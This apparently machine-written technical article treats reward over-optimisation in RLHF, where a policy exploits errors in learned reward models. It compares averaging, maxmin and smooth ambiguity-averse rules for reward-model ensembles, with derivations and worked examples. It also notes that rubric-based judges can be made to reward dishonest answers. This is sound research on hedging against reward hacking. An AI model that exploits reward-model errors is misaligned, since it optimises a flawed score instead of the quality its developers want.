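# Smooth ambiguity aversion and maxmin as hedges against reward over-optimisation

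## Reward over-optimisation and the idea of hedging with several reward models

Reward over-optimisation is a failure in AI training in which a language model's score on a learned measure of quality keeps rising after the quality itself has stalled or begun to fall. The measure is a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences to give any response a numerical score. It stands in for the true reward, meaning the quality the developer wants, and its scores contain errors. Training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, because it reinforces high-scoring responses whether or not they deserve their scores.

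One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, with some caution about responses on which the scores diverge. There is more than one way to be cautious, and choosing between them is an instance of an older problem in economics and decision theory: how to act when several models of the world are plausible and nobody knows which is right.

### From preferences to a score

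Few people can mark an answer out of ten and mean the same thing by a seven from one day to the next. Saying which of two answers is better is easier, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. To turn the picks into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step. It gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

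P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points 95 per cent. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. For each comparison the loss is

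−log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Comparing scores from two separately trained reward models therefore means little until they are put on a common scale. The comparisons also record which response won but not by how much. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, point out that the error in a score can be arbitrarily large even when the loss is perfectly minimised. The choices are noisy too, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent.

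### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy. It samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

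Developers normally add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the reference policy π₀, the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It takes the ratio between the probability that the new policy gives a response and the probability that the old one gave it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's responses. With a coefficient β on the penalty, training tries to

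maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy reweights each of the reference policy's responses by exp(score/β). A one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds relative to another by 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the policy moves away from the reference policy and puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

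Best-of-n has no β, but it also shifts the distribution of responses. The KL divergence of this shift is conventionally computed as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The computation required grows much faster than the divergence.

### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking the true reward through a training run takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3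 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two short formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
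- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b take different values for the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and b sets how fast errors reduce that improvement. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

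Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

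Gao and colleagues explain the shape by separating two effects. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, the top-scoring response is partly lucky, and if the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of any lead in score is real on average. Well-behaved noise slows the improvement but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to the second effect, the policy's drift towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will also give an absurdly long answer a high score.

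The experiment is now four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family, but the pattern also appears in newer work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Without the fitted constants, that formula gives about 40 per cent more improvement for 500 times as much data. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps slowly, which is one reason to ask whether developers could make better use of the scores they already have.

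Neither experiment measures the gap between a gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also suspected that their setting might not carry over to real training because the errors of different reward models are correlated. This concern matters much more when a developer relies on several reward models.

### Why a weak penalty amplifies errors

The fitted curves describe over-optimisation without deriving it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues supply a derivation, and its core is short. Write the learned score as the true reward r* plus an error ε, so that r(y) = r*(y) + ε(y), and put this into the formula for the best policy:

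π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(r*(y)/β) · exp(ε(y)/β)

Without its last factor, the right-hand side is the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. Training on the learned score therefore yields that ideal policy with every response reweighted by exp(ε/β). Their Proposition 3 converts this into an exact expression for the true reward lost:

loss = Cov( r*, w · (1 − exp(ε/β) / E*[exp(ε/β)]) )

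Here w is the ideal policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's, E* is an average under the ideal policy, and the covariance is taken over responses from the reference policy. If the error is the same for every response, the fraction equals one and nothing is lost, because only differences in score matter. If the errors vary, their effect depends on β. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.2, and each halving of β squares the factor.

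Overrating a response does more damage than underrating one. A good response that the reward model underrates by a point loses weight by the same factor, but other good responses can usually take its place. A bad response that the reward model badly overrates can end up with most of the policy's probability. This is the basic reason to want a rule that leans towards pessimism.

The exponential describes only the weights, and the loss itself can never exceed the range of the true reward. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, but the three training algorithms they tried, including the widely used PPO, fell well short. They did not test over-optimisation itself, so the evidence that real training follows this mechanism is its fit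 with curves like those of Gao and colleagues.

A KL penalty also cannot separate the true reward from the error. The same β divides both, so raising it suppresses both. To suppress only the error, a developer needs some information about which high scores to distrust.

That need remains despite changes in training practice. For tasks that a program can check, developers now often use the check itself as the reward. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with a language model that judges responses against written rubrics, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers. Model judges can be exploited too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested eleven rubric generators on unanswerable tasks and found that the rubrics could be made to reward a dishonest answer over an honest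 one at rates from 8 per cent for the best generators to 26 per cent for the smallest.

### Several models and Ellsberg's urns

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and each model in it is a member. Coste and colleagues built theirs by training five copies of one network on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Such copies should give similar scores when the preference data largely determine the score, but they can disagree when the data provide little information. A developer can therefore treat disagreement as a warning without knowing the true reward. Getting this warning takes fairly little compute, since fine-tuning a few copies of an existing model requires far less than pretraining a bigger one. The warning fails when every member makes the same mistake, because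 their scores then agree.

Suppose four reward models score two responses on a common scale. The first response gets a 2 from every model. The second gets 4, 4, 4 and −2, so its average is higher, at 2.5. The scores alone do not show whether the second response is excellent and the fourth model scored it wrongly, or whether the response benefits from a flaw that the other three models share and only the fourth scored it correctly.

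Economists have argued about choices of this kind since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg made a puzzle about urns famous. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A bet pays a dollar if the player names a colour and then draws it. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but either way they would rather draw from the first urn. No single set of probabilities can justify this, because the player would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the second urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

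The first urn presents risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known. The second presents ambiguity, where the probability itself is uncertain, and preferring the first urn is ambiguity aversion. An ensemble of reward models involves both risk and ambiguity. If a developer knew which member was right, they could calculate a policy's expected reward by averaging that member's scores over the responses the policy might produce. Not knowing which member is right is like not knowing the mix in the second urn.

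The comparison fails in one respect, and the difference strengthens the case for caution. Some people explain the usual choice by suspicion, saying that players behave as if the experimenter had stocked the second urn against them. That suspicion is misplaced in the laboratory, since the player can pick either colour and nobody changes the balls afterwards. But something close to it is true in reward optimisation, because optimisation selects the top-ranked responses for their high scores, and so partly for the errors in those scores.

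Methods of combining reward models differ in how much they penalise a response when the models disagree about it. Averaging uses only the mean score, so disagreement carries no penalty. Maxmin, which the reward-model literature calls worst-case optimisation, values a response at its lowest score. The smooth ambiguity model, from the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, lies between the two. It lowers a response's value gradually as disagreement grows, and the developer sets how steeply. In the example above, averaging picks the second response and maxmin picks the first, while the smooth model could pick either, depending on the level of ambiguity aversion the developer chooses.

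## How averaging, maxmin and smooth ambiguity aversion score the same response

Economic theorists devised maxmin and the smooth model for bets and investments, so using them on reward models means deciding what corresponds to a bet, a probability and a payoff. One formula then covers averaging, maxmin and the smooth model. Its single setting gives averaging at zero and maxmin at infinity.

### From bets to reward models

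Decision theorists call an option an act, f, which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, a bet on drawing a red ball pays a dollar in the states where the ball is red and nothing in the others. A utility function u measures how good each consequence is, and the act's expected utility under a probability distribution p over the states is E_p[u(f)]. Someone who finds several distributions plausible gets several expected utilities for the same act and needs a rule for combining them.

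The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a cautious person ranks acts by the lowest of these values:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here C is a set of probability distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on a person's choices, and two of them matter for reward models. Uncertainty aversion requires that, if two acts are equally good, choosing between them at random is at least as good as either. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, illustrate this with Ellsberg's urns, where a player facing the urn of unknown composition can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name and then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Certainty-independence requires that mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. As a result, adding a constant to every utility,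 or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes which act ranks highest.

The smooth model came later, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It keeps all the expected utilities and averages them after a transformation:

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_p[u(f)] ) ]

The second-order prior μ gives each distribution a weight, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility under the averaged probabilities. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, a gain under one distribution counts for less than an equal loss under another, and disagreement between distributions lowers V. The model represents belief and attitude separately, using μ for belief and φ for attitude. In the maxmin formula, the set C can reflect both, since a person might enlarge it after becoming less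 informed or more cautious.

An example in the working version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), is already close to an ensemble. A manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, receives different probabilities, and has some prior opinion of each expert's credibility. Reward models can take the experts' place:

| In decision theory | With several reward models |
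|---|---|
| an act f | a policy, or a single response y |
| a probability distribution p | a member of the ensemble |
| the expected utility of f under p | the policy's expected reward according to member i, written J_i, or the score R_i(y) of a single response |
| the second-order prior μ | weights μ_i on the K members, adding up to 1 |

The match is slightly imperfect because the manager's experts disagree about what will happen, while reward models disagree about what a response is worth. Everyone agrees on what success is worth in the manager's case, and the developer knows how likely the policy is to give the response. Both formulas still apply because they use only the list of expected utilities, one for each expert or reward model.

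Suppose for now that the policy always gives the same response, so that each member's expected reward is its score, R_i. Averaging values the response at Σ μ_i R_i, maxmin values it at the lowest R_i, and the smooth model values it at Σ μ_i φ(R_i).

### The exponential form and its certainty equivalent

The smooth model leaves φ open, and the usual choice is

φ(z) = −exp(−αz)

where α is the ambiguity aversion coefficient. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this form, together with the straight line, has a special property. Raising every expected utility by the same amount never changes how a person ranks acts, and no other shape of φ guarantees this. In economics the property is mainly a convenience. For reward models it is close to a necessity, since the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. With a logarithmic φ, for instance, the developer's choice of zero would affect the ranking,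 and any response with a negative score would have no value at all.

The transformed values are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into rewards. The certainty equivalent c is the undisputed reward that the rule values the same as the conflicting scores. It satisfies

−exp(−αc) = −Σ μ_i exp(−αR_i)

and taking logarithms gives

c = −(1/α) log Σ μ_i exp(−αR_i)

In the earlier example, four equally weighted members score one response 4, 4, 4 and −2, and all four score another response 2. The second response has a certainty equivalent, c, of 2 whatever α is. For the first response, c is 2.13 when α = 0.1, 0.49 when α = 0.5, −0.62 when α = 1 and −1.72 when α = 5. The preference switches from the first response to the second at α ≈ 0.13.

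These values run from the mean, 2.5, towards the minimum, −2. To see why, take the lowest score R_min outside the logarithm:

c = R_min − (1/α) log Σ μ_i exp(−α(R_i − R_min))

The sum is at most 1 and at least μ_m, the weight of the lowest-scoring member. So c is at least R_min and exceeds it by at most (1/α) log(1/μ_m). With K equally weighted members the gap is at most (log K)/α, which goes to zero as α grows. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the general result that maxmin is the limit of their model under infinite ambiguity aversion. In that limit a member with zero weight still has no influence, but the size of a positive weight stops mattering, so a member with a weight of one in a million can set the value on its own.

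For small α, a series expansion shows what the rule penalises first:

c = mean − (α/2) · variance + (α²/6) · third central moment − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative when one score is far below the rest, so this term penalises a lone low score more than a lone high one. Dropping everything after the second term leaves the variance penalty, mean − λ · variance, with λ = α/2. This shortened formula is exact if the scores are normally distributed, but at large α it can give a value below the lowest score.

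The exponential form is also sensitive to the units of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on rankings as doubling α, so a value of α means little until the developer specifies the scale of the scores. Offsets between members matter too. Raising all of one member's scores by s does not change how averaging ranks the responses, because every response gains the same bonus. Under the smooth rule, the offset multiplies that member's weight by exp(−αs), and under maxmin, a member whose scores are low enough determines the value of every response.

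### An adversary who reweights the members

The same certainty equivalent also solves a different problem, which gives α a second interpretation. Imagine an adversary who wants the response to look bad and may replace the weights μ_i with other weights q_i. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between the two sets of weights:

c = min over q of { Σ q_i R_i + (1/α) · KL(q ‖ μ) }

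*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) contains a short derivation for a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the uncertainty concerns how the environment behaves. The adversary's best choice is

q_i = μ_i exp(−αR_i) / Z, with Z = Σ μ_i exp(−αR_i)

Therefore log(q_i/μ_i) = −αR_i − log Z, and averaging this over q gives KL(q ‖ μ) = −α Σ q_i R_i − log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the two score terms and leaves −(1/α) log Z, which is the certainty equivalent. For the scores 4, 4, 4 and −2 with α = 0.5, the adversary raises the fourth member's weight from 25 to 87 per cent.

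The adversary's penalty for changing the weights is 1/α. If the penalty is infinite, the weights don't change, which is averaging. If it is zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, which is maxmin. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, derive the smooth model this way. Their decision-maker has a prior over models but worries that it is wrong, and guards against an adversary who distorts it. They recognise the resulting formula as a special case of the model of Klibanoff and colleagues. On this reading, α measures distrust of the weights. That suits a developer who gave every member equal weight for lack of a better option, though it leaves open how to choose the weights.

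A developer could also limit the adversary to any q whose divergence from μ is at most ε. This is an instance of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with C as the set of mixtures of the members within that limit. Their rule is broader than the maxmin in the reward-model literature, which corresponds to letting C contain every mixture. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization* shows how the limit relates to the penalty on divergence. When the limit binds, the result is the smooth formula minus ε/α, with α adjusted for each option until the adversary's divergence is exactly ε. An option whose scores are twice as spread out gets half the α. The version with a fixed limit therefore doesn't depend on the units of the scores, while the smooth rule with a fixed α does.

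### The same formula in RLHF

Research on reward models reached this formula without going through the economics of ambiguity. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as a random variable r with its own distribution. They let an adversary distort that distribution at a KL price of β and obtain

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

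This is the certainty equivalent above with α = 1/β. Hahami and colleagues call it the entropic risk measure, its name in finance, and do not connect it with the smooth ambiguity model. They use it to organise the three rules that Coste and colleagues had proposed for ensembles. Averaging is the limit as β goes to infinity, taking the minimum is the limit as β goes to zero, and the variance penalty is the expansion truncated after its second term. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test which rule works best.

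Hahami and colleagues treat the members as a small sample from a wider distribution of possible rewards. They calculate that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent, and the higher terms are even harder to estimate, so they recommend the variance penalty as a default over the full formula. Klibanoff and colleagues' framework avoids this sampling problem because μ covers all the candidates the decision-maker considers relevant. Applying it to an ensemble requires the strong assumption that the five members are the only possibilities.

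In the derivation β is both the policy's KL coefficient and the adversary's price. Hahami and colleagues tie the two together for simplicity and note that they need not be equal. Tying them does make the three rules easy to compare. Since the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), write u_i = exp(R_i/β) for the multiplier that member i would give a response on its own. The combined multipliers are then

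- the geometric mean of the u_i under averaging, because exp(Σ μ_i R_i/β) is a weighted product of the u_i
- the harmonic mean under the smooth rule with α = 1/β, because exp(c/β) = 1 / Σ(μ_i/u_i)
- the smallest u_i under maxmin.

The harmonic mean of K equally weighted members is at most K times its smallest entry, whereas the geometric mean has no such limit. In an ensemble of five, a single low score therefore limits the harmonic-mean multiplier to five times what that member alone would give, however high the other four scores are.

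If α and β are separate, the smooth rule gives the power mean of order −αβ, from a family that includes all three means. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) point out the same identity in *RVPO*, but their method applies the exponential formula to scores for different objectives, such as the separate criteria of a medical rubric. A low score there shows that a response fails one requirement. An ensemble contains rival estimates of one reward, so a low score may be a mistake.

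The arithmetic mean of exp(r/β) also belongs to the family. Hahami and colleagues obtain it in a second derivation by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty about r. The resulting score, +β log E[exp(r/β)], rises with disagreement, so one very high score can give a response a high overall score even when the others are low. Plain averaging of r is more cautious than this rule.

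### Three responses and five reward models

Suppose five equally weighted members score three responses. Response A is safe and unremarkable, and all five members give it a 1. Response B scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, but it is actually bad, and four members fail to detect its flaw. Response D scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, but it is actually good, and the fifth member is wrong about it.

Averaging scores B at 2.2, D at 1.6 and A at 1, so it ranks both disputed responses above the safe one, with the bad response first. Maxmin scores A at 1, D at 0 and B at −1, so it avoids B but also rejects D, which would have been better than A.

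The smooth rule ranks B below A when B's average of exp(−αR_i) is larger than A's:

(4·exp(−3α) + exp(α)) / 5 > exp(−α)

Multiplying both sides by 5·exp(α) and writing x = exp(2α) gives x + 4/x > 5, which for positive α means x > 4. The rule therefore rejects B when α exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. For D, the same steps give the same inequality with x = exp(α), so the rule rejects D only when α exceeds ln 4, about 1.39. Between those values, it ranks D first, A second and B last, which is the correct order.

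The variance penalty can also do this. B has a variance of 2.56 and D a variance of 0.64, so the penalty rejects B when λ is above 0.469 and D when λ is above 0.9375. These variances are the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of members. Hahami and colleagues divide by one fewer, as statisticians do when estimating variance from a sample, which lowers the thresholds to 0.375 and 0.75.

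The next table shows each response's score at α = 1. It also shows each response's share of the policy's output at β = 1, assuming the reference policy produces all three equally often.

| Response | Averaging | Smooth, α = 1 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 1.00, 16% | 1.00, 35% | 1.00, 67% |
| B (truly bad) | 2.20, 54% | 0.54, 22% | −1.00, 9% |
| D (truly good) | 1.60, 30% | 1.18, 42% | 0.00, 24% |

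Even under the smooth rule the bad response keeps 22 per cent, because a KL coefficient β of 1 allows only a modest departure from the reference policy. Lowering β would concentrate the policy on D, but only if α stayed fixed. If α is tied to 1/β, it falls in its useful range only when β is between 0.72 and 1.44. At β = 0.1 the tied rule has α = 10, gives D a certainty equivalent of 0.16 and rejects it, much as maxmin does. This is a good reason to set α and β separately, as Montero and colleagues did in their rubric experiments. Their KL coefficient was 0.04 and their counterpart of α rose to 2 during training, whereas tying the two would have made it 25.

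Relative to A, response B gains two points from four members and loses two from the fifth. D is the same gamble at half the stakes. Averaging and maxmin ignore scale, so they must accept both gambles or refuse both. A milder maxmin rule that caps the adversary's budget has the same limitation, since B and D both fall below A once the fifth member's weight passes one half. The smooth rule treats them differently only because its aversion grows with the stakes.

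However, a large disagreement between members does not prove that a response is flawed. If B were the good response and D the bad one, the smooth rule would accept both, reject both, or accept only D, whatever the value of α. The example favours the smooth rule because it assumes that the response with the larger disagreement is the flawed one. There is some reason to expect this pattern, since optimisation selects the responses that members overrate most, but only experiments can show how often it holds.

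### Pessimism about responses and pessimism about policies

So far each rule has judged one response at a time. Hahami and colleagues apply the formula in this way, and worst-case optimisation works response by response too. The original theory applies φ at a later stage. It first averages over everything an act might lead to, under each model separately, and only then penalises disagreement between the averages. For a policy, that means computing each member's expected reward J_i over all the policy's responses and valuing the policy at

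−(1/α) log Σ μ_i exp(−αJ_i)

The two procedures can lead to different choices. Suppose two equally weighted members score response y₁ at 2 and 0, response y₂ at 0 and 2, and response y₃ at 0.9 and 0.9. A policy that gives y₁ half the time and y₂ half the time has an expected reward of 1 according to both members, so it beats y₃ at every level of ambiguity aversion. Response-level pessimism scores each response separately, so it doesn't account for this. It scores y₁ and y₂ at 0.57 each with α = 1 and at 0 with maxmin, while y₃ scores 0.9 in both cases. It therefore chooses y₃ with maxmin and with any α above about 0.2.

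The coin toss over Ellsberg's urn works the same way. Uncertainty aversion, the condition in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, allows a mixture to be better than its parts because it hedges between models. Penalising each response separately loses that benefit. In the smooth model, the coefficient α applies only to uncertainty about which model is right. A developer might also worry that a user sees only one response, which could be the bad one, but dislike of variation in outcomes under a known model is risk aversion and belongs in the utility function.

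The adversary's choice of weights helps explain the gap. In the response-level version, the adversary chooses new weights for every response, so it can shift weight to the second member for y₁ and to the first for y₂. In the policy-level version, it must choose one set of weights for the whole policy. This limits how far it can lower the policy's value, so with the same α that value is never lower at the policy level than at the response level.

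If one member is right about everything but the developer does not know which, policy-level maxmin describes the problem correctly, and response-level maxmin guards against something that cannot happen. Reward models seldom behave like that, since a member may score medical answers well but overrate confident prose about history. If the correct member can vary independently from one response to the next, the candidates include every way of assigning a member to each response. The worst candidate then gives each response the lowest score it receives from any member, which is the score response-level maxmin uses.

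Policy-level pessimism can also fail badly. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of prompt, each with a flawed response like B that gets a 3 from four members and −1 from the fifth, and a different member gives the −1 for each kind. A policy that always gives the flawed response has an expected reward of 2.2 under every member. Because the members' averages are identical, the policy-level rule applies no penalty at any α, and even maxmin ranks this policy above one that always earns a 1 from every member. Scoring the responses separately with α = 1 would give each flawed response 0.54, which is below 1, and so avoid them all. Which version is better therefore depends on whether errors persist across a member's judgements or vary from one response to the next.

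Training at the policy level is only slightly more complicated than training on an average. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, derived the necessary gradient for an agent that is uncertain about its environment. It is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate models, with more weight on the models under which the current policy does badly. For reward models the procedure would be:

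1. Sample responses from the current policy, score them with every member, and average each member's scores to estimate J_i.
2. Give member i a weight w_i proportional to μ_i exp(−αJ_i), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Train the policy for a short time on the weighted score Σ w_i R_i(y), with the usual KL penalty.
4. Return to the first step, because the expected rewards have changed with the policy.

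Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use separate samples for the weights and for the gradient, so that chance errors in one do not contaminate the other.

With the three responses above and α = 1, a policy that initially always gives y₁ has expected rewards of 2 and 0. The first member's weight falls to 0.12 and the second's rises to 0.88. The weighted scores are 0.24 for y₁, 1.76 for y₂ and 0.9 for y₃, so training moves the policy towards y₂. As y₂ becomes more common, the expected rewards become equal and the weights return to one half each. At that point y₁ and y₂ both score 1, and y₃ still scores 0.9. The training in the third step has to be brief, because a long run on fixed weights would make the policy always give y₂ and reverse the imbalance.

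Once the weights settle, the KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(Σ w_i R_i(y)/β). Averaging would produce the same policy if the developer had chosen the weights w_i from the start, so each response again gets a geometric mean of the members' multipliers. Within any one prompt, a single low score no longer caps a response's multiplier as it does under the harmonic mean. Best-of-n sampling normally uses the response-level rule, because it chooses separately for each prompt.

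## The case for maxmin

Best-of-n sampling needs a single score for each response, and defenders of maxmin say it should be the lowest one that any member gives. Their main argument is a short proof. Let r*(y) be the true reward of response y, and suppose that member i does not overrate it, so that R_i(y) ≤ r*(y). Then

min over j of R_j(y) ≤ R_i(y) ≤ r*(y)

The first inequality holds because the lowest score is never higher than any member's score, and the second holds by assumption. So if at least one member's score for a response is not too high, the lowest score is not too high either.

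### What the guarantee assumes

This is the one-honest-member guarantee, where "honest" means only that a member does not overrate the response being scored. The developer does not need to know which member is honest, and it can be a different one for each response. The other members can be wrong by any amount. The assumption has to hold for every response the policy might give, including the unusual ones that heavy optimisation finds, and it fails when all the members overrate the same response. The guarantee also requires the members' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. A developer can supply one by measuring each score as a lead over a reference response, in which case at least one member must not overstate that lead.

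The guarantee also limits how much a developer can lose by choosing the response with the highest minimum. Write m(y) for the lowest score of response y, ŷ for the response that maxmin picks and y* for the response that is truly best. Since ŷ has the highest minimum,

r*(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) ≥ m(y*), and so r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ r*(y*) − m(y*)

The loss is at most the amount by which the lowest score underrates the best response. Errors in scoring the other responses don't affect this bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the same argument for any lower confidence bound, an estimate that the true value probably exceeds. If the developer instead picks the response with the highest average score, the bound also includes the amount by which the average overrates that response, which tends to be large under best-of-n.

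Coste and colleagues go further and write that optimisation will not lead to over-optimisation as long as one member of the ensemble does not overestimate the reward. This is slightly too strong, because maxmin can still lower the true reward. Suppose one response has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1, while another has 2 for both. Neither lowest score exceeds the true reward, but maxmin moves the policy from the first response to the second, and the true reward falls from 5 to 2. The guarantee only rules out a true reward below the lowest score, which is the one the developer sees.

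### No prior and no coefficient

The smooth model needs a prior over models, which Gilboa and Marinacci count as a disadvantage because a person may not have the information to supply one. Maxmin needs neither a prior nor a value of α, and Coste and colleagues list having no settings to tune as a major advantage.

Maxmin is also unaffected by duplicate ensemble members. In the earlier example, one response scores 4, 4, 4 and −2, the other scores 2 from every member, and averaging prefers the first. If the three members that agree are near-copies, a developer might reasonably count them once, which lowers the first response's average to 1 and reverses the preference. Its minimum is −2 either way, so maxmin prefers the second response in both cases. Averaging and the smooth rule can correct for copies only if someone notices them and adjusts the weights.

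Gilboa and Marinacci respond to the old objection that worst-case reasoning is almost paranoid, since nature has no reason to pick the least favourable model. They argue that the set of models in the theory need not include everything a person considers possible, because a less cautious person acts as if the set were smaller. An ensemble of five reward models is a small set in this sense. Many other reward functions fit the same comparisons, and taking the minimum over all of them would be much more pessimistic. Suspicion is also more justified with reward models than with Ellsberg's urns, because optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

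### Pessimism and data coverage

Research on offline learning, in which an algorithm has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more, gives maxmin its main theoretical support. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features of a response. Their method first finds the weights that best fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. It then draws a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability, and picks the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable weights in the region. This is maxmin at the policy level, with a continuous set of reward models. The worst case has a simple form:

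worst-case reward = estimated reward − radius of the region × uncertainty about the policy's features

With N comparisons, the bound on the loss relative to the best policy is proportional to √(d/N) times a coverage term. That term is small when the comparisons are informative about how the best policy's responses differ from a reference response. The dataset doesn't have to cover bad responses or contain the best policy's exact responses, because with a linear reward, evidence about a feature carries over to other responses. The same bound holds relative to any other policy, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, the method still competes with the policies they cover well.

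Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, regardless of the number of comparisons N. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks as 1/√N. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends pessimism to best-of-n and likewise requires coverage only of the optimal responses.

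These results support pessimism in general, not specifically taking the minimum over an ensemble, because the formula above is a mean minus a penalty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. An ensemble can stand in for the region of plausible weights, but nothing guarantees that the true reward lies within the range predicted by five copies trained with different seeds.

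*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ensemble case. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the policy implies a reward, β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), up to a constant for each prompt. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into K parts and trains one policy on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the K policies assigns, after a correction that puts their implied rewards on a common zero point. The resulting policy is the KL-penalised optimum for the lowest of the K implied rewards.

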